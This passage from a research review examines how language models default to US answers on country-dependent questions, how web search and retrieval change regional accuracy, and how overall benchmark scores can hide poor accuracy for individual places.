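Mor-Lan and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, built a test called LocQA to measure these defaults and published it in April 2026. It has 44 questions about facts that vary by country, such as the emergency phone number and the shape of a stop sign, and none of the questions names a country. Annotators translated the questions into 12 languages and, for each language, wrote the correct answers for countries where it has at least a million native speakers. This gave 49 language-country pairs, which the paper calls locales. The United States is in two, one for English and one for Spanish.

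The researchers put the questions to 32 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, without any instructions. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then identified which countries' answers each response contained. It agreed with human markers on 92% of a sample of 80.

They measured US bias in the 11 languages other than English. A simple count of US answers would be misleading, because other countries sometimes have the same rule, so the formula subtracts the matches expected by coincidence:

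US bias = share of responses that contain the US answer − average share of the language's countries where the US answer is also correct

For example, the legal drinking age in the United States is 21. LocQA's German questions cover Germany, Austria and Switzerland, none of which has a drinking age of 21, so a model that answers "21" in German adds 1 − 0/3, or 1, to the total. The Indonesian questions cover Indonesia and Malaysia, where the age is also 21, so the same answer adds 1 − 2/2, or 0. The score is the average over the questions in each language and then over the 11 languages, so that Spanish, with 20 countries, doesn't dominate the result.

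On average, 50% of responses contained the US answer, compared with an expected 26%, a bias of 0.24. Bias across models ranged from about 0 for Falcon 3 to 0.42 for Grok 4.

### How much of the bias is error

A response in German that gives the correct German ages and adds that the age is 21 in the United States counts exactly as much as one that says only "21". Much of the measured bias is therefore extra information. Mor-Lan and colleagues sorted the responses into types, and the three main ones were:

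| Type | What the response does | Share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Adds the US answer to a correct local one | 17.5% |
| Selection | Chooses an answer that is right in the US and in some of the language's countries, but not all | 8.7% |
| Erasure | Gives the US answer instead of any local one | 6.5% |

Most of the remaining US answers were coincidental matches.

Only erasure produces an answer that is wrong in every country LocQA covers for the language, and it occurred in about one in fifteen responses. Readers can sometimes spot this error. Asked in French when "the constitution" was signed, one model replied that the United States Constitution was signed on 17 September 1787. A reader in Lyon would notice the wrong country because the answer names it, but an answer of just "21" gives no such clue.

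An example of selection is a model answering "911" when somebody asks in Spanish for the emergency number. That is right in Mexico but wrong in Spain, where the number is 112.

Intrusion is often harmless and can even be good practice. When asked in Korean for "my" international phone code, one model said it depends on the location and listed the codes for Korea, the United States and Canada, and Japan. That is close to the best possible answer to a question that names no country, yet it counts toward the model's measured US bias. The answer does show that the United States is the country models tend to add.

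A model can also look less biased by giving vague answers. In 18.2% of responses, the marking model found neither a correct local answer nor the US one, and models that gave more such responses scored lower on US bias. The ranking of models stayed much the same when Mor-Lan and colleagues excluded these responses, with a rank correlation of 0.81.

LocQA's low US bias score for law is poor evidence that models avoid US defaults on legal questions. The score was 0.05, compared with 0.30 for "State and Country", but the law category has just three questions. Two of them, on jaywalking fines and pepper spray, have yes-or-no answers, which often match the US answer by coincidence. LocQA also puts the drinking age, parental leave and the minimum age for a driver's licence under "State and Country", although these are matters of law too.

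Mor-Lan and colleagues also compared base models with instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches a model to follow requests, raised US bias in every model family they tested. They call this a "cultural alignment tax", but the main cause seems to be that tuned models list more answers. The increase in answers per question correlated at 0.95 with the increase in US bias. A base model tends to answer for one country, while a tuned model tends to mention several, usually including the United States. Tuning may therefore have made the models more helpful to some users even though it raised their bias scores.

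### When the question names the country

A second version of the test included the country in the prompt, as in "Locale: Mexico. What is the currency?" The model no longer had to assume a country, so any remaining errors must have another cause. Among models with more than 70% accuracy, the more accurate ones tended to have a larger share of errors that contained the US answer (a correlation of 0.64).

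A better model may give the US answer less often overall, even if a larger share of its errors contain it. For example, a model that is wrong 30% of the time, with the US answer in a tenth of its errors, gives that answer in 3% of all its responses. A better model that is wrong 10% of the time, with the US answer in a fifth of its errors, does so in only 2%. The marking instructions also counted wrong answers that mentioned the US rule only for comparison. Still, the result suggests that when a strong model answers incorrectly about a named country, it often gives the American fact instead, perhaps because it never learned the local one.

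A model can also mix up countries when one question names several, as in Yang and colleagues' matching task. Someone comparing employment rules across countries is probably safer asking about one country at a time.

### Which country a language brings to mind

Many languages are spoken in several countries, and some of those countries appear too often in models' answers while others appear too rarely. Mor-Lan and colleagues measured this by dividing each country's share of the models' answers by its share of the answer key, so a ratio of 1 means that the country appears as often as it should. In Spanish, the United States, Spain, Mexico and Argentina appeared too often, and Honduras, Bolivia, Nicaragua and El Salvador too rarely. In French, France appeared too often, and Haiti, Mali and the Democratic Republic of the Congo too rarely.

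The ratio rose by about 0.19 for each tenfold increase in the number of people in the country who speak the language. This logarithmic fit explained 41% of the variation (R² = 0.41), while a straight-line fit explained only 14%. The number of speakers may partly stand in for the amount of text about each country, but the researchers did not test this. It can't be the whole explanation, because the Democratic Republic of the Congo has tens of millions of French speakers and is still underrepresented.

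Instruction tuning generally made these ratios more equal, again probably because tuned models list more countries. The correlation with the number of answers was weaker here, at 0.47, and could be due to chance.

Wang and Suresh looked more closely at public rules and services, using 60 short prompts in English and Chinese, such as "Unemployment insurance and its coverage". They removed anything that pointed to a country. They gave the prompts to four American models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and three Chinese models, including DeepSeek. Each model answered with no added instruction, with an instruction to be helpful and concise, and with an instruction to give only one answer. One bilingual annotator labelled each of the 2,520 responses by the country it assumed. A second annotator relabelled 150 of them and agreed with the first on 83%.

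The table combines the results for all seven models.

| Instruction | English prompts: assumes the US | Chinese prompts: assumes China |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 51% |
| Be helpful and concise | 25% | 45% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

The last row gives the paper's headline figures, but comparing the rows is more informative. When models weren't forced to give a single answer, they usually answered the English prompts in general terms or by comparing countries. Forcing a single answer tripled the share of answers that assumed the United States. In Chinese, models already assumed China about half the time, and forcing a single answer barely changed this. An application that tells a model to be brief and commit to one answer could therefore make it assume the wrong country for English-speaking users, a mistake it would otherwise mostly avoid.

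The developer's nationality mattered much less than the language. When forced to give one answer in English, the Chinese models assumed the United States 81% of the time, more often than the American models did (70%). In Chinese, the American models almost never assumed the United States.

These figures also overstate how often a user would be misled. An answer that opens with "In the United States" gets the same label as one that applies US rules without saying so, though a user can see the assumption only in the first. China is also a more reasonable guess for a Chinese prompt than the United States is for an English one. The Chinese prompts were in simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong, while English is an official language in dozens of countries. The guess is still wrong for someone in California who asks in Chinese about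 Californian unemployment benefits.

Real questions contain more clues than these short phrases. In *WildSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) put about 3,000 English-language questions from real chatbot conversations to GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without web search, about 9% of the responses defaulted to US laws, institutions or norms when the question gave no sign of a country. Many of the questions, such as one about foods high in protein, have much the same answer everywhere, so the rate must be higher among questions whose answers depend on the country.

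### Stating the scope

The easiest remedy is for the model to state which country its answer is for. In *Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice*, Escher, Elliott and colleagues (2026) asked several generations of OpenAI models whether shouting "I resign" at a manager counts as a resignation. GPT-5.5 Pro opened its answer with "Assuming you're in California". A user in Leeds would know at once that the answer might not apply and could ask again.

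Naming the assumed country takes only half a sentence, but it works only if the user reads it and realises that the law may differ elsewhere. It should therefore come first, as Wang and Suresh recommend, rather than in a note at the end. A user outside the assumed country also gets no useful answer until they write again. A model can help more of these users by briefly covering several countries, but the answer soon becomes long, and a list of four or five will rarely include countries such as Bhutan.

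### Asking the user

Replying with "Which country are you in?" avoids guessing, but the user has to send another message before getting any answer. If the guess would be right for 80% of users, guessing and stating which country the answer covers requires an extra message in 20% of conversations, while asking first requires one in all of them. Asking is better when the guess is likely to be wrong, or when a user who missed the stated country could lose money or a legal right.

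The model's question about location also has to be specific enough. Knowing that the user means Canada isn't enough to tell them how long a landlord may keep a deposit, because the provinces and territories set their own rules. A better question would be "Which country, and which state or province?" For a parking rule, the model would need the town. It should also ask where the flat or job is, or where the tax return will be filed, since the user may live somewhere else.

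Current chatbots don't seem to ask users enough questions. Escher and colleagues had four lawyers review conversations about immigration, foreclosure and personal injury, and in all three fields the chatbots failed to ask for facts they needed. These were mostly facts about the user's situation, such as injuries after a car accident, so the finding is only indirect evidence about whether chatbots ask where the user is.

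In the same audit, 21 of 23 models also gave legal advice, as opposed to general information, more often when the prompt included the user's location, with a typical increase of 4.4 percentage points. This is useful when the model has accurate information about the local law, but for a place with little documentation it could turn a vague but harmless answer into a specific and wrong one.

### Using the account's location

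An application can also pass the country from the user's account or device to the model, so the user doesn't have to state it. The results from Okite and colleagues suggest that models would nearly always tailor their answers to that country. A stored setting is also much more dependable than having the model infer the country from past conversations. When Okite and colleagues hid the clue in one of 200 earlier chats, the best memory system put the right chat among its top five only 3% of the time on questions about age, location or religion. They deliberately chose chats on unrelated topics, so finding the clue should be easier in ordinary use, but a country setting makes the search unnecessary.

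One drawback of telling a model the user's location is that it affects answers that have nothing to do with location. In *Unintended Effects of Geographic Conditioning in Large Language Models*, Col and Chan (2026) gave five models 100 prompts unrelated to any place, and repeated them with the user's supposed country set to each of 193 countries. When asked for a metaphor involving time, a model that had been told the user was in Kiribati wrote that time is "a tide in Kiribati". Llama 3.1-8B mentioned the country in 31.7% of answers when it was in both the system instructions and a user profile, compared with 0.04% when the model had no location. Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned the country in 16% of answers when it was in a profile and 3.8% when it was in the system instructions.

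These system instructions also told the models to "avoid being generic", which may have encouraged local references. Even replacing the country with "Unknown" raised Llama's rate to between 0.5% and 2.9%, partly because the model sometimes treated it as a real place. An application that doesn't know the user's location should therefore leave the field out. Most of these mentions would only be annoying, and the study did not test whether they made factual answers less accurate.

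Naming an irrelevant country in a prompt can do more harm in medicine. In *Does Country Matter?*, Munira and Kabir (2026) asked two small models to screen people in Bangladesh for chronic kidney disease, then changed only the country in the prompt. Qwen3 8B detected all 65 cases when the prompt said Bangladesh, India or China, but only 50 when it said Norway or Iceland. Mistral 7B's answers hardly changed, except that it wrongly flagged 20 of 91 healthy people when the country was the United Arab Emirates. The changes didn't follow the actual differences in disease rates between countries. The study included only people whom both models had first classified correctly, so the scores could only fall, and it didn't test whether other irrelevant changes to the prompt had similar effects.

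An account's location shows where the user is, which may not be the place they are asking about. A Bhutanese nurse in Perth could get Australian rules when she asks about her old flat in Thimphu. If the model used the location as a first guess and stated it at the start of the answer, she could correct the mistake in one message. The model should use the location only when the answer varies by place, and a country named in the question should always override it.

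## What web search and document retrieval change

Web search should help most where a model has stored the least information. The best models can probably recall California's deposit rule without searching, and any system that can open the Bhutanese parliament's website can read the Tenancy Act there. In WorldBench, search nearly closed the gap between rich and poor countries for the one model that could use it, but all the answers were in a single set of tables. Search has a much more mixed record when the answers are scattered across statutes, court rulings and county websites.

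### How a search can go wrong

When a chatbot searches the web, a place with little written about it can be at a disadvantage at every step. The model first decides whether to search and writes a query. A search engine returns a ranked list of pages, and the application picks out the passages that look most relevant, because whole pages are often too long to use. The model then writes an answer from those passages.

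The search query may leave out the place or use a term that isn't used there. If someone in Sydney asks how to get a "security deposit" back, the search may return mostly American pages, because the question doesn't mention a country and Australian law calls the deposit a "bond". The model may also skip the search and answer from memory. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) tested six chatbots on US voting rules with web search switched on. Only a third of the answers without citations were complete, and those answers probably lacked citations because the model hadn't searched.

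A web search may find nothing useful. Some small towns presumably keep their parking ordinances on paper, or in scanned files that search engines can't read. A search may also find a repealed law, such as Bhutan's Tenancy Act of 2004, or an unreliable page. *We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026) describes a Washington Post test in which ChatGPT gave the wrong congressional district for an address in Burke County, Georgia. ChatGPT cited myvotega.com, a site that labels much of its content as AI-generated. The man who runs the site called himself "just a guy with a laptop" and was surprised that ChatGPT had cited him. Hundreds of correct pages would compete with a similar mistake about Los Angeles, but few sites cover voting in Burke County.

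Even the right document can mislead if the application picks the wrong passage. Statutes often put a rule in one section, its exceptions in another and the definitions at the beginning. If the model receives only the rule, its answer can't account for the exceptions.

A model can also leave out an exception when it writes the answer. Utah asks people who vote by post to write a four-digit identification number on the ballot envelope, but in 2026 officials can still count a ballot without it if the signature matches. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this rule directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature check. In answers to three broader questions about voting by post, only 9 of 36 mentioned the number, and 4 of those explained that a ballot without it could still count.

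Small disadvantages at each step compound. Suppose each of the four steps succeeds 95% of the time for questions about California and 85% of the time for questions about Bhutan. If the failures are independent, the model answers 0.95⁴, or 81%, of the California questions correctly and 0.85⁴, or 52%, of the Bhutan questions. The 10-point difference at each step produces a 29-point difference in final accuracy.

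Stored knowledge probably also protects against bad search results. If a page says that landlords in California have 14 days to return a deposit, a model that has learned the 21-day rule has a reason to look further, but it has no such reason when it reads a wrong figure for Bhutan and hasn't learned the rule there.

### Fact-checking claims from six regions

*Understanding Inequality of LLM Fact-Checking over Geographic Regions* (Coelho, Mirza and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison of models with and without documents. Its 600 claims come from news published between 2017 and 2023, with 100 from each of six regions. Half are true claims from leading news outlets in each region, and half are false claims from the fact-checking service of the news agency AFP.

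GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 had to label each claim "true", "false" or "unclear". The researchers ran the test under three conditions:

- The model saw only the claim.
- The model could look up Wikipedia pages, in up to 15 steps.
- The model received the article that settled the claim. For a false claim this was AFP's fact-check, and for a true claim it was the news story that the claim came from.

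Like the paper, the table groups North America, Europe and Asia-Pacific as the Global North, and Africa, Latin America and the Middle East as the Global South. An "unclear" result counts as wrong.

| Condition | Model | Global North | Global South | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | GPT-4o | 74.7% | 55.3% | 19.4 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | 77.7% | 14.3 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 89.0% | 75.3% | 13.7 |
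| Wikipedia | GPT-4o | 42.3% | 23.3% | 19.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.0% | 34.0% | 29.0 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 88.3% | 72.0% | 16.3 |
| Article supplied | GPT-4o | 99.7% | 97.7% | 2.0 |
| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.0% | 98.3% | 0.7 |
| | Llama 3.3 | 99.7% | 98.3% | 1.4 |

With Wikipedia, the gap doubled for Claude and stayed the same for GPT-4o. It grew slightly for Llama, but chance could easily explain the increase. When the models had the article, the gap almost closed for all three. Claude's accuracy on African claims was 66% with the claim alone, 24% with Wikipedia and 98% with the article.

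Coelho and colleagues note that GPT-4o and Claude did worse with access to Wikipedia than random guessing would. Their scores fell because they abstained far more often. GPT-4o answered "unclear" to 184 claims without Wikipedia and 396 with it. For Claude the number rose from 49 to 285. When the models answered "true" or "false", they were no less accurate than before. GPT-4o was wrong in 6.3% of these answers without Wikipedia and 3.4% with it, and Claude in 7.6% both times.

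In the Wikipedia condition, most of the regional gap for these two models therefore comes from how often they gave an answer. Claude failed to label 87 more claims correctly for the Global South than for the Global North. But it gave only 24 wrong labels across all six regions, so abstentions account for at least 63 of the 87. Llama, by contrast, rarely abstained, and at least half of its gap consists of wrong answers.

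Wikipedia is also a poor place to check a viral rumour. One claim quoted Vladimir Putin as supposedly criticising "rich Africans". GPT-4o tried to open sections called "Controversies" and "Racism and xenophobia" on Putin's page, neither of which exists, then read "Public image" and answered "false". A search of the whole web might well have found AFP's fact-check, so the Wikipedia condition probably understates how well retrieval would work with a good search engine.

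The condition in which the model was given an article makes retrieval look better than it is, because the model didn't have to find anything. Fact-checks also accompanied only false claims, so it could have scored well just by distinguishing one kind of article from the other. The result does show that these models, all now superseded, could use a suitable article about Africa almost as well as one about North America. Most of the remaining difficulty is in finding a suitable article, and for many claims about thinly documented places none exists.

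### Unemployment insurance in 50 states

Legal questions are a harder test of reading. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor compare the states' unemployment insurance laws on 101 points, such as who qualifies and how states calculate payments. The comparison takes a team more than six months and fills about 200 pages. Hariri and Ho turned its tables into LaborBench (2025), which tests whether models can find the same answers in the statutes. The follow-up paper, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), reports that standard retrieval got about 70% of the yes-or-no questions right, although its table of results gives 66%.

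Afane and colleagues tested three specialised tools on 1,647 of these questions. Two were commercial survey features from the legal publishers Westlaw and LexisNexis, and the third was STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped build.

| System | Accuracy | Share of its "yes" answers that were right | Share of true "yes" cases it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard retrieval | 66% | 57% | 81% |
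| Westlaw AI | 58% | 50% | 91% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| STARA | 83% | 76% | 87% |
| STARA, after corrections | 92% | 94% | 89% |

The commercial tools made opposite errors. Westlaw reported far too often that a state had a given rule, with 596 false positives, while Lexis+ missed most of the states that did have it. The published error counts imply that "yes" was the right answer to 40% to 45% of the questions, so answering "no" every time would have scored about as well as Westlaw. Westlaw also limited queries to 300 characters, which forced the researchers to cut most of the background from each question.

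STARA's advantage comes from how it prepares the text. Standard retrieval typically cuts a document into passages and fetches the few that look most similar to the question. STARA records where each provision sits in the legal code and adds the definitions, cross-references and parent sections needed to understand it. A keyword filter then narrows the set of provisions, and a language model assesses each one that remains. STARA is therefore less likely to miss an exception in another section, although the filter can remove a relevant provision.

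Some of STARA's apparent errors were omissions in the government's tables. The Department of Labor listed ten states with self-employment assistance, which lets people draw unemployment benefits while they start a business. STARA found nine of these states and five others. Of those five, Maryland and Vermont had active programmes, California and Washington had laws allowing them, and Minnesota ran a similar scheme under another name.

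Correcting such omissions raised STARA's accuracy to 92%, but that is probably somewhat too high. The researchers rechecked only the questions on which STARA disagreed with the government, so they would not have noticed a law that both had missed. They didn't make the same corrections for Westlaw and Lexis+, so the fair comparison is still STARA's original 83% against their 58% and 64%.

These results are averages over all states, so they don't show whether the tools did worse on small states than on large ones. The examples of individual states do show how hard it is to establish that a law does not exist. One question was whether a state may deduct overpaid food stamps from somebody's unemployment benefits. Alabama has a statute that allows this, and Alaska doesn't. STARA got both right. Westlaw answered "yes" for Alaska and cited unrelated sections, while Lexis+ left both states off its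 list, which was right for Alaska and wrong for Alabama.

All 50 states publish their codes online in English, so LaborBench tests how well systems search and read statutes, not whether the statutes are available. That makes STARA's result encouraging for a place like Bhutan, whose Tenancy Act is also online in English. STARA's method doesn't require hundreds of articles about a law. But STARA covers only statutes, and a similar tool that searched only Saudi Arabia's data protection law would miss the 72-hour deadline in the implementing regulations.

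### Voting rules in the 2026 midterms

In June 2026, De la Fuente and colleagues at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which researches disinformation, collected 2,400 chatbot answers. They wrote 20 questions for each of ten US states, with 15 ordinary voter questions and five based on false or disputed claims. They put every question to six chatbots in English and Spanish. Analysts then compared the answers to the ordinary questions with information from official sources.

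In English, 71% of these answers were accurate and complete, 16% were incomplete, and 12% were outdated or wrong. GPT-5.5 did best, at 89%, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash at 84%. The other four (Grok 4.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Meta's Muse Spark) scored between 61% and 66%. When the chatbots answered the same questions in Spanish, the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55%, an effect of language rather than place.

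Errors varied by state. Only 7% of the answers about Georgia were outdated or wrong, compared with 28% for Ohio, where just 52% of answers were accurate and complete. These figures apparently combine English and Spanish. Georgia and Ohio have similar populations, so the amount of text about each state probably doesn't explain the difference. The report instead points to Ohio's layered, conditional rules. For example, chatbots often gave wrong instructions about which polling place voters should use if they had missed the deadline to report a new address.

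The state figures are rough. Eight of the 15 ordinary questions differed by state, and one question that every chatbot gets wrong lowers a state's accuracy by almost 7 points. The researchers also chose states where rules had recently changed or were in dispute, and asked each question only once. The smallest of the ten states, Utah, has about 3.5 million people, so the test can't show how chatbots do on smaller states such as Wyoming or Vermont.

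Even with web search, chatbots can give outdated answers about a well-documented place when the law has changed recently. In Arizona, if officials can't match the signature on a postal ballot, the voter has a few days to confirm it. The deadline used to be five business days after a federal election, but a temporary law made it five calendar days for elections from 2024 to 2026. Five of the six chatbots gave the old deadline. For the election on 3 November 2026, that meant 10 November instead of 8 November, so a voter who trusted the answer could have confirmed the signature two days late.

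A larger study commissioned by the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good covered 63 close races and seven chatbots. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that 13.9% of the October answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9% could have caused a voter to miss a deadline or a required step. About a third of Claude's answers to these questions had such errors, compared with a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. Gardner's summary compares results by chatbot and kind of question, but not by state.

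NPR covered the study in McQue's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026). The companies' replies to NPR appear in Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026). Anthropic replied that the researchers had collected some answers through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from the developer interface and the website and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. OpenAI's objection seems to concern a different test in the same article, in which NPR pressed chatbots to recommend candidates. Meta, also part of that test, pointed to its spending on safety and security.

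Anthropic's objection also applies to the study by de la Fuente and colleagues, which used developer interfaces for every chatbot except Meta's. But the Washington Post also found many errors when it asked six chatbots for voter guides for addresses in every US county. Of more than 3,000 guides, about 41% named the right congressional district, about 11% named a wrong one, and 48% didn't name one.

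Companies can avoid some of these problems by replacing open search with data from a trusted partner. In *Election information and safeguards in 2026*, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would show users in the United States voting information from the nonprofit Democracy Works. Elsewhere, the company promised to keep improving web search. Such partnerships may reduce errors, although Schaul and Duncan found serious errors despite them. The partnerships also depend on data that someone has already collected and checked, so they are likely to reach well-documented places first.

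### When search makes places equal

Search can make a model about equally reliable on two places when both have a current official text online, the text states the answer directly, and the system finds the right part of it. National statistics often meet these conditions, as do many simple legal rules. A model with no stored knowledge of Bhutan can read in the country's Tenancy Act that a deposit may not exceed two months' rent, and should then be as reliable on that rule as it is on California's deposit limit.

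Search can't make a model equally reliable about two places if one of them has no up-to-date text online. If a town has never put its parking ordinance online, a better search engine won't find it. If the ordinance is online but out of date, a model that would have said "I don't know" without search may instead give a wrong answer with an official-looking citation.

In many cases in between, the law is available but little else is. For a Californian tenant's question, search finds government guides that explain the rule and its exceptions in plain English, so the model mostly has to repeat them. For Bhutan, the model has to interpret the statute itself and check it against the 2021 regulations. The models in Coelho and colleagues' test were at least 97% accurate in every region when they had an article that settled the matter, while standard retrieval on LaborBench, which required interpreting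 statutes, was about 70% accurate. The two tests differ in many ways, so the size of the gap means little. Still, models are probably less reliable for places without explanatory guides, even after search has found the laws.

US voting rules are an unusually favourable test for chatbots with search. De la Fuente and colleagues point out that election officials, charities and journalists all write about these rules, while less visible civic procedures get much less coverage. If the chatbots give an incomplete, outdated or wrong answer 29% of the time about voting, they may well do worse on the rules for appealing a property tax bill in the same states.

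### Checking citations against the official text

A citation helps only if somebody checks it. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the sources chatbots cited and the accuracy of their answers. Government sites made up 95% of GPT-5.5's citations and only 38% of Gemini's, yet these were the two most accurate chatbots.

A person or a second model can check an answer by opening the cited provision and seeing whether it supports the claim. This would catch the most common citation errors in the tests by Curran and colleagues and by Manrique and colleagues, where the law was real but the cited provision did not support the model's claim. It would also catch the invented 21-day deadline for Bhutan, because the Act contains no such number.

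The check works as well for Bhutan as for California when the official text is online and the checker can read it. It may be more useful for Bhutan, where the first answer is more likely to be wrong. But it won't reveal a rule that the answer left out, or a later change that isn't in the cited text. All six chatbots said in at least one language that Pennsylvania officials could reject a postal ballot solely because the date on its envelope was missing or wrong, although a court had ruled otherwise in 2025. Someone who checked that answer against the statute could easily have found support for it.

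To find such changes, a checker has to look for later amendments and court rulings as well as the provision itself. News reports and legal databases make this fairly easy in a well-documented jurisdiction, but in a thinly documented one the checker may find nothing and wrongly conclude that the law is unchanged.

Users can check an answer themselves if the chatbot directs them to the right page, but it often doesn't. The States United Democracy Center, a US nonprofit, examined nearly 1,000 answers from ChatGPT and Google's AI in late 2025 and early 2026. Fewer than half directed voters to their state's official election website.

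### Asking the same question several times

Asking a model the same question several times exposes guesses that vary, and this gave some warning of errors in both WorldBench and Curran and colleagues' test. It works less well when a model tends to repeat the same wrong guess. Suppose a system accepts an answer if at least four of five attempts agree. If a model has stored California's rule and gives it 95% of the time, the correct answer will be accepted 98% of the time. If a model has not stored Bhutan's rule but answers "30 days" 70% of the time because that is common elsewhere, the wrong answer will still be accepted 53% of the time.

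Search can make agreement among attempts even less informative. If only one page covers a rule, all five attempts will probably use it and agree whether or not it is right. A heavily documented place has more independent pages, so an error on one of them is more likely to produce disagreement.

Asking different chatbots doesn't solve this. Five chatbots from different companies gave Arizona's old signature deadline, presumably because they had all learned or found it on similar pages. For a thinly documented place, it is safer to count the independent, current sources that support an answer than the times a model repeats it.

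### Abstaining

A system can make fewer false statements about places with little documentation by answering only when it has good evidence, but people in those places then get fewer answers. In Coelho and colleagues' Wikipedia condition, GPT-4o was rarely wrong when it gave a definite answer, but it gave one for only 34% of the claims and left more of the Global South's claims unanswered. Similarly, in the Washington Post's test, ChatGPT, Google AI Mode and Perplexity named the wrong congressional district least often, but only because they usually didn't name one.

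For a deadline or a voting rule, this is normally a good trade, because a wrong answer can do more harm than a missing one. But error rates then need to appear next to the share of questions answered. Otherwise, a chatbot that refuses nearly every question about Bhutan would look more reliable on Bhutan than on California.

Abstention also depends on the model detecting when its evidence is weak. The search results are probably a better guide to this than the model's stated confidence, which was a poor guide in Alrajeh's results for Saudi law. The system could be set to answer only if it has a current official text for the right jurisdiction and can quote the sentence that supports its answer.

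When a search finds nothing, the model should report that rather than claim that no rule exists. Lexis+ found only 29% of the state provisions it should have found in LaborBench, so a state's absence from its results was weak evidence that the state had no such law. STARA searched each state's whole unemployment insurance code and found 87%, so a state's absence from its results was stronger evidence. A model that has read all of Bhutan's Tenancy Act can tell the tenant in Thimphu that the Act sets no number of days. If it has seen only a few search results, it should say so and suggest checking the tenancy agreement and asking the ministry.

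## How an overall score can conceal weak regions, and what that means for safety claims

Someone choosing a chatbot for a tenants' advice service in Sydney wants to know how accurate it is on New South Wales law. They will usually find only one overall score for each test, averaged over all the questions regardless of place. Even a correct score may be almost useless for Sydney, because very different mixtures of high and low regional accuracy can produce the same average.

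### One model, several overall scores

An overall score is a weighted average of the scores for each group of questions:

overall accuracy = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + wₙaₙ

Here a₁ is the model's accuracy on questions about the first place, and w₁ is the weight that place receives. Whoever calculates the score chooses the weights, which add up to 1.

Most tests count every question equally, so a place's weight in the overall score is proportional to the number of questions about it, often without anybody having decided what that weight should be. A company that knows what its users ask can instead weight each place by how often people ask about it. Another option is to score each place separately and average those scores, which gives Bhutan as much weight as the United States.

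The choice of weights can affect an overall score more than the choice of model. In Alrajeh's test of legal citations, Nemotron had an accuracy of 0.89 on the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and 0.29 on Saudi Arabia's (the PDPL). The table combines these two results using different weights. The last two rows are invented examples.

| Weighting | GDPR | PDPL | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
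| Equal weight for each law | 50% | 50% | 0.59 |
| By items, in a test with mostly GDPR questions | 90% | 10% | 0.83 |
| By use, in a company that works mostly in Saudi Arabia | 10% | 90% | 0.35 |

The model gives the same answers in every row. Its actual overall accuracy in the study was 0.60, close to the figure in the first row, because Alrajeh wrote the same number of questions about each law, an even balance that few tests have.

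The weights also determine how much each improvement raises the overall score. In the test with 90% GDPR questions, raising accuracy on the GDPR from 0.89 to 0.95 would add 0.054 to the overall score. Doubling accuracy on the PDPL, from 0.29 to 0.58, would add only 0.029. The overall score could even rise while the model got much worse on Saudi law. If accuracy rose to 0.93 on the GDPR and fell to 0.05 on the PDPL, the overall score would increase from 0.83 to 0.84.

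Buyers who compare models by overall scores can miss differences that matter to them. Nemotron and GPT-OSS both had an overall accuracy of 0.60 in Alrajeh's test, and they made up citations in 26% and 24% of all responses, respectively. On the PDPL alone, Nemotron made up citations in 53% of responses and GPT-OSS in 38%. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but a Saudi company would want to look into it before choosing between them.

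### How wrong a model can be about one place

A low overall error rate puts surprisingly little limit on the error rate for a single place. Let e be the overall error rate and w the share of questions about the place. If p is the error rate for that place and r is the error rate for everywhere else, then

e = wp + (1 − w)r

Since r can't be negative, wp can't be larger than e, and so

p ≤ e/w

A place's error rate can be at most e/w, where e is the overall error rate and w is the place's share of the questions. If w is smaller than e, this bound is above 100%, so the overall score sets no limit on the place's error rate.

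A model with an overall error rate of 3% could be wrong on every question about Bhutan if those questions make up 0.5% of the test. In a test of 10,000 questions, it would get 300 wrong, and those could include all 50 about Bhutan.

Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions with an overall error rate of 3%, and its 300 errors include all 50 questions about Bhutan. Its error rate on the other 9,950 questions is 2.5%, so missing every Bhutan question raises the overall rate by only about half a percentage point.

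An overall score can limit the error rate for only a small share of countries. If a model's overall error rate is 3%, it could be wrong on every question about a country that supplies 3% of the questions or less. At most 33 countries can each supply more than that, so the score sets no limit for more than 160 of the world's roughly 200 countries. Even a country that supplies 10% of the questions could have an error rate of 30%.

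The bound is the worst case, not an estimate. In principle, the error rate for Bhutan could be calculated exactly from the rate everywhere else, but a small uncertainty in that rate produces a large uncertainty in the result. If the rate elsewhere is 2.8%, the rate for Bhutan is 43%, but if it is 2.9%, Bhutan's is 23%. The only practical way to measure the rate for Bhutan is to ask enough questions about Bhutan.

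Averaging has the same effect within a country or continent. A score for the United States can conceal a county where the model gets nearly everything wrong, and a score for Africa can conceal a country where it does equally badly.

### The American majority in ListQA

ListQA, Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran's test of questions with list answers, is a good real example because they published the number of questions about each country. Of its 9,045 questions, 7,049 (78%) are about the United States. Another 15 countries, including Brazil, Egypt and Japan, have about 120 questions each, and no other country has more than 15.

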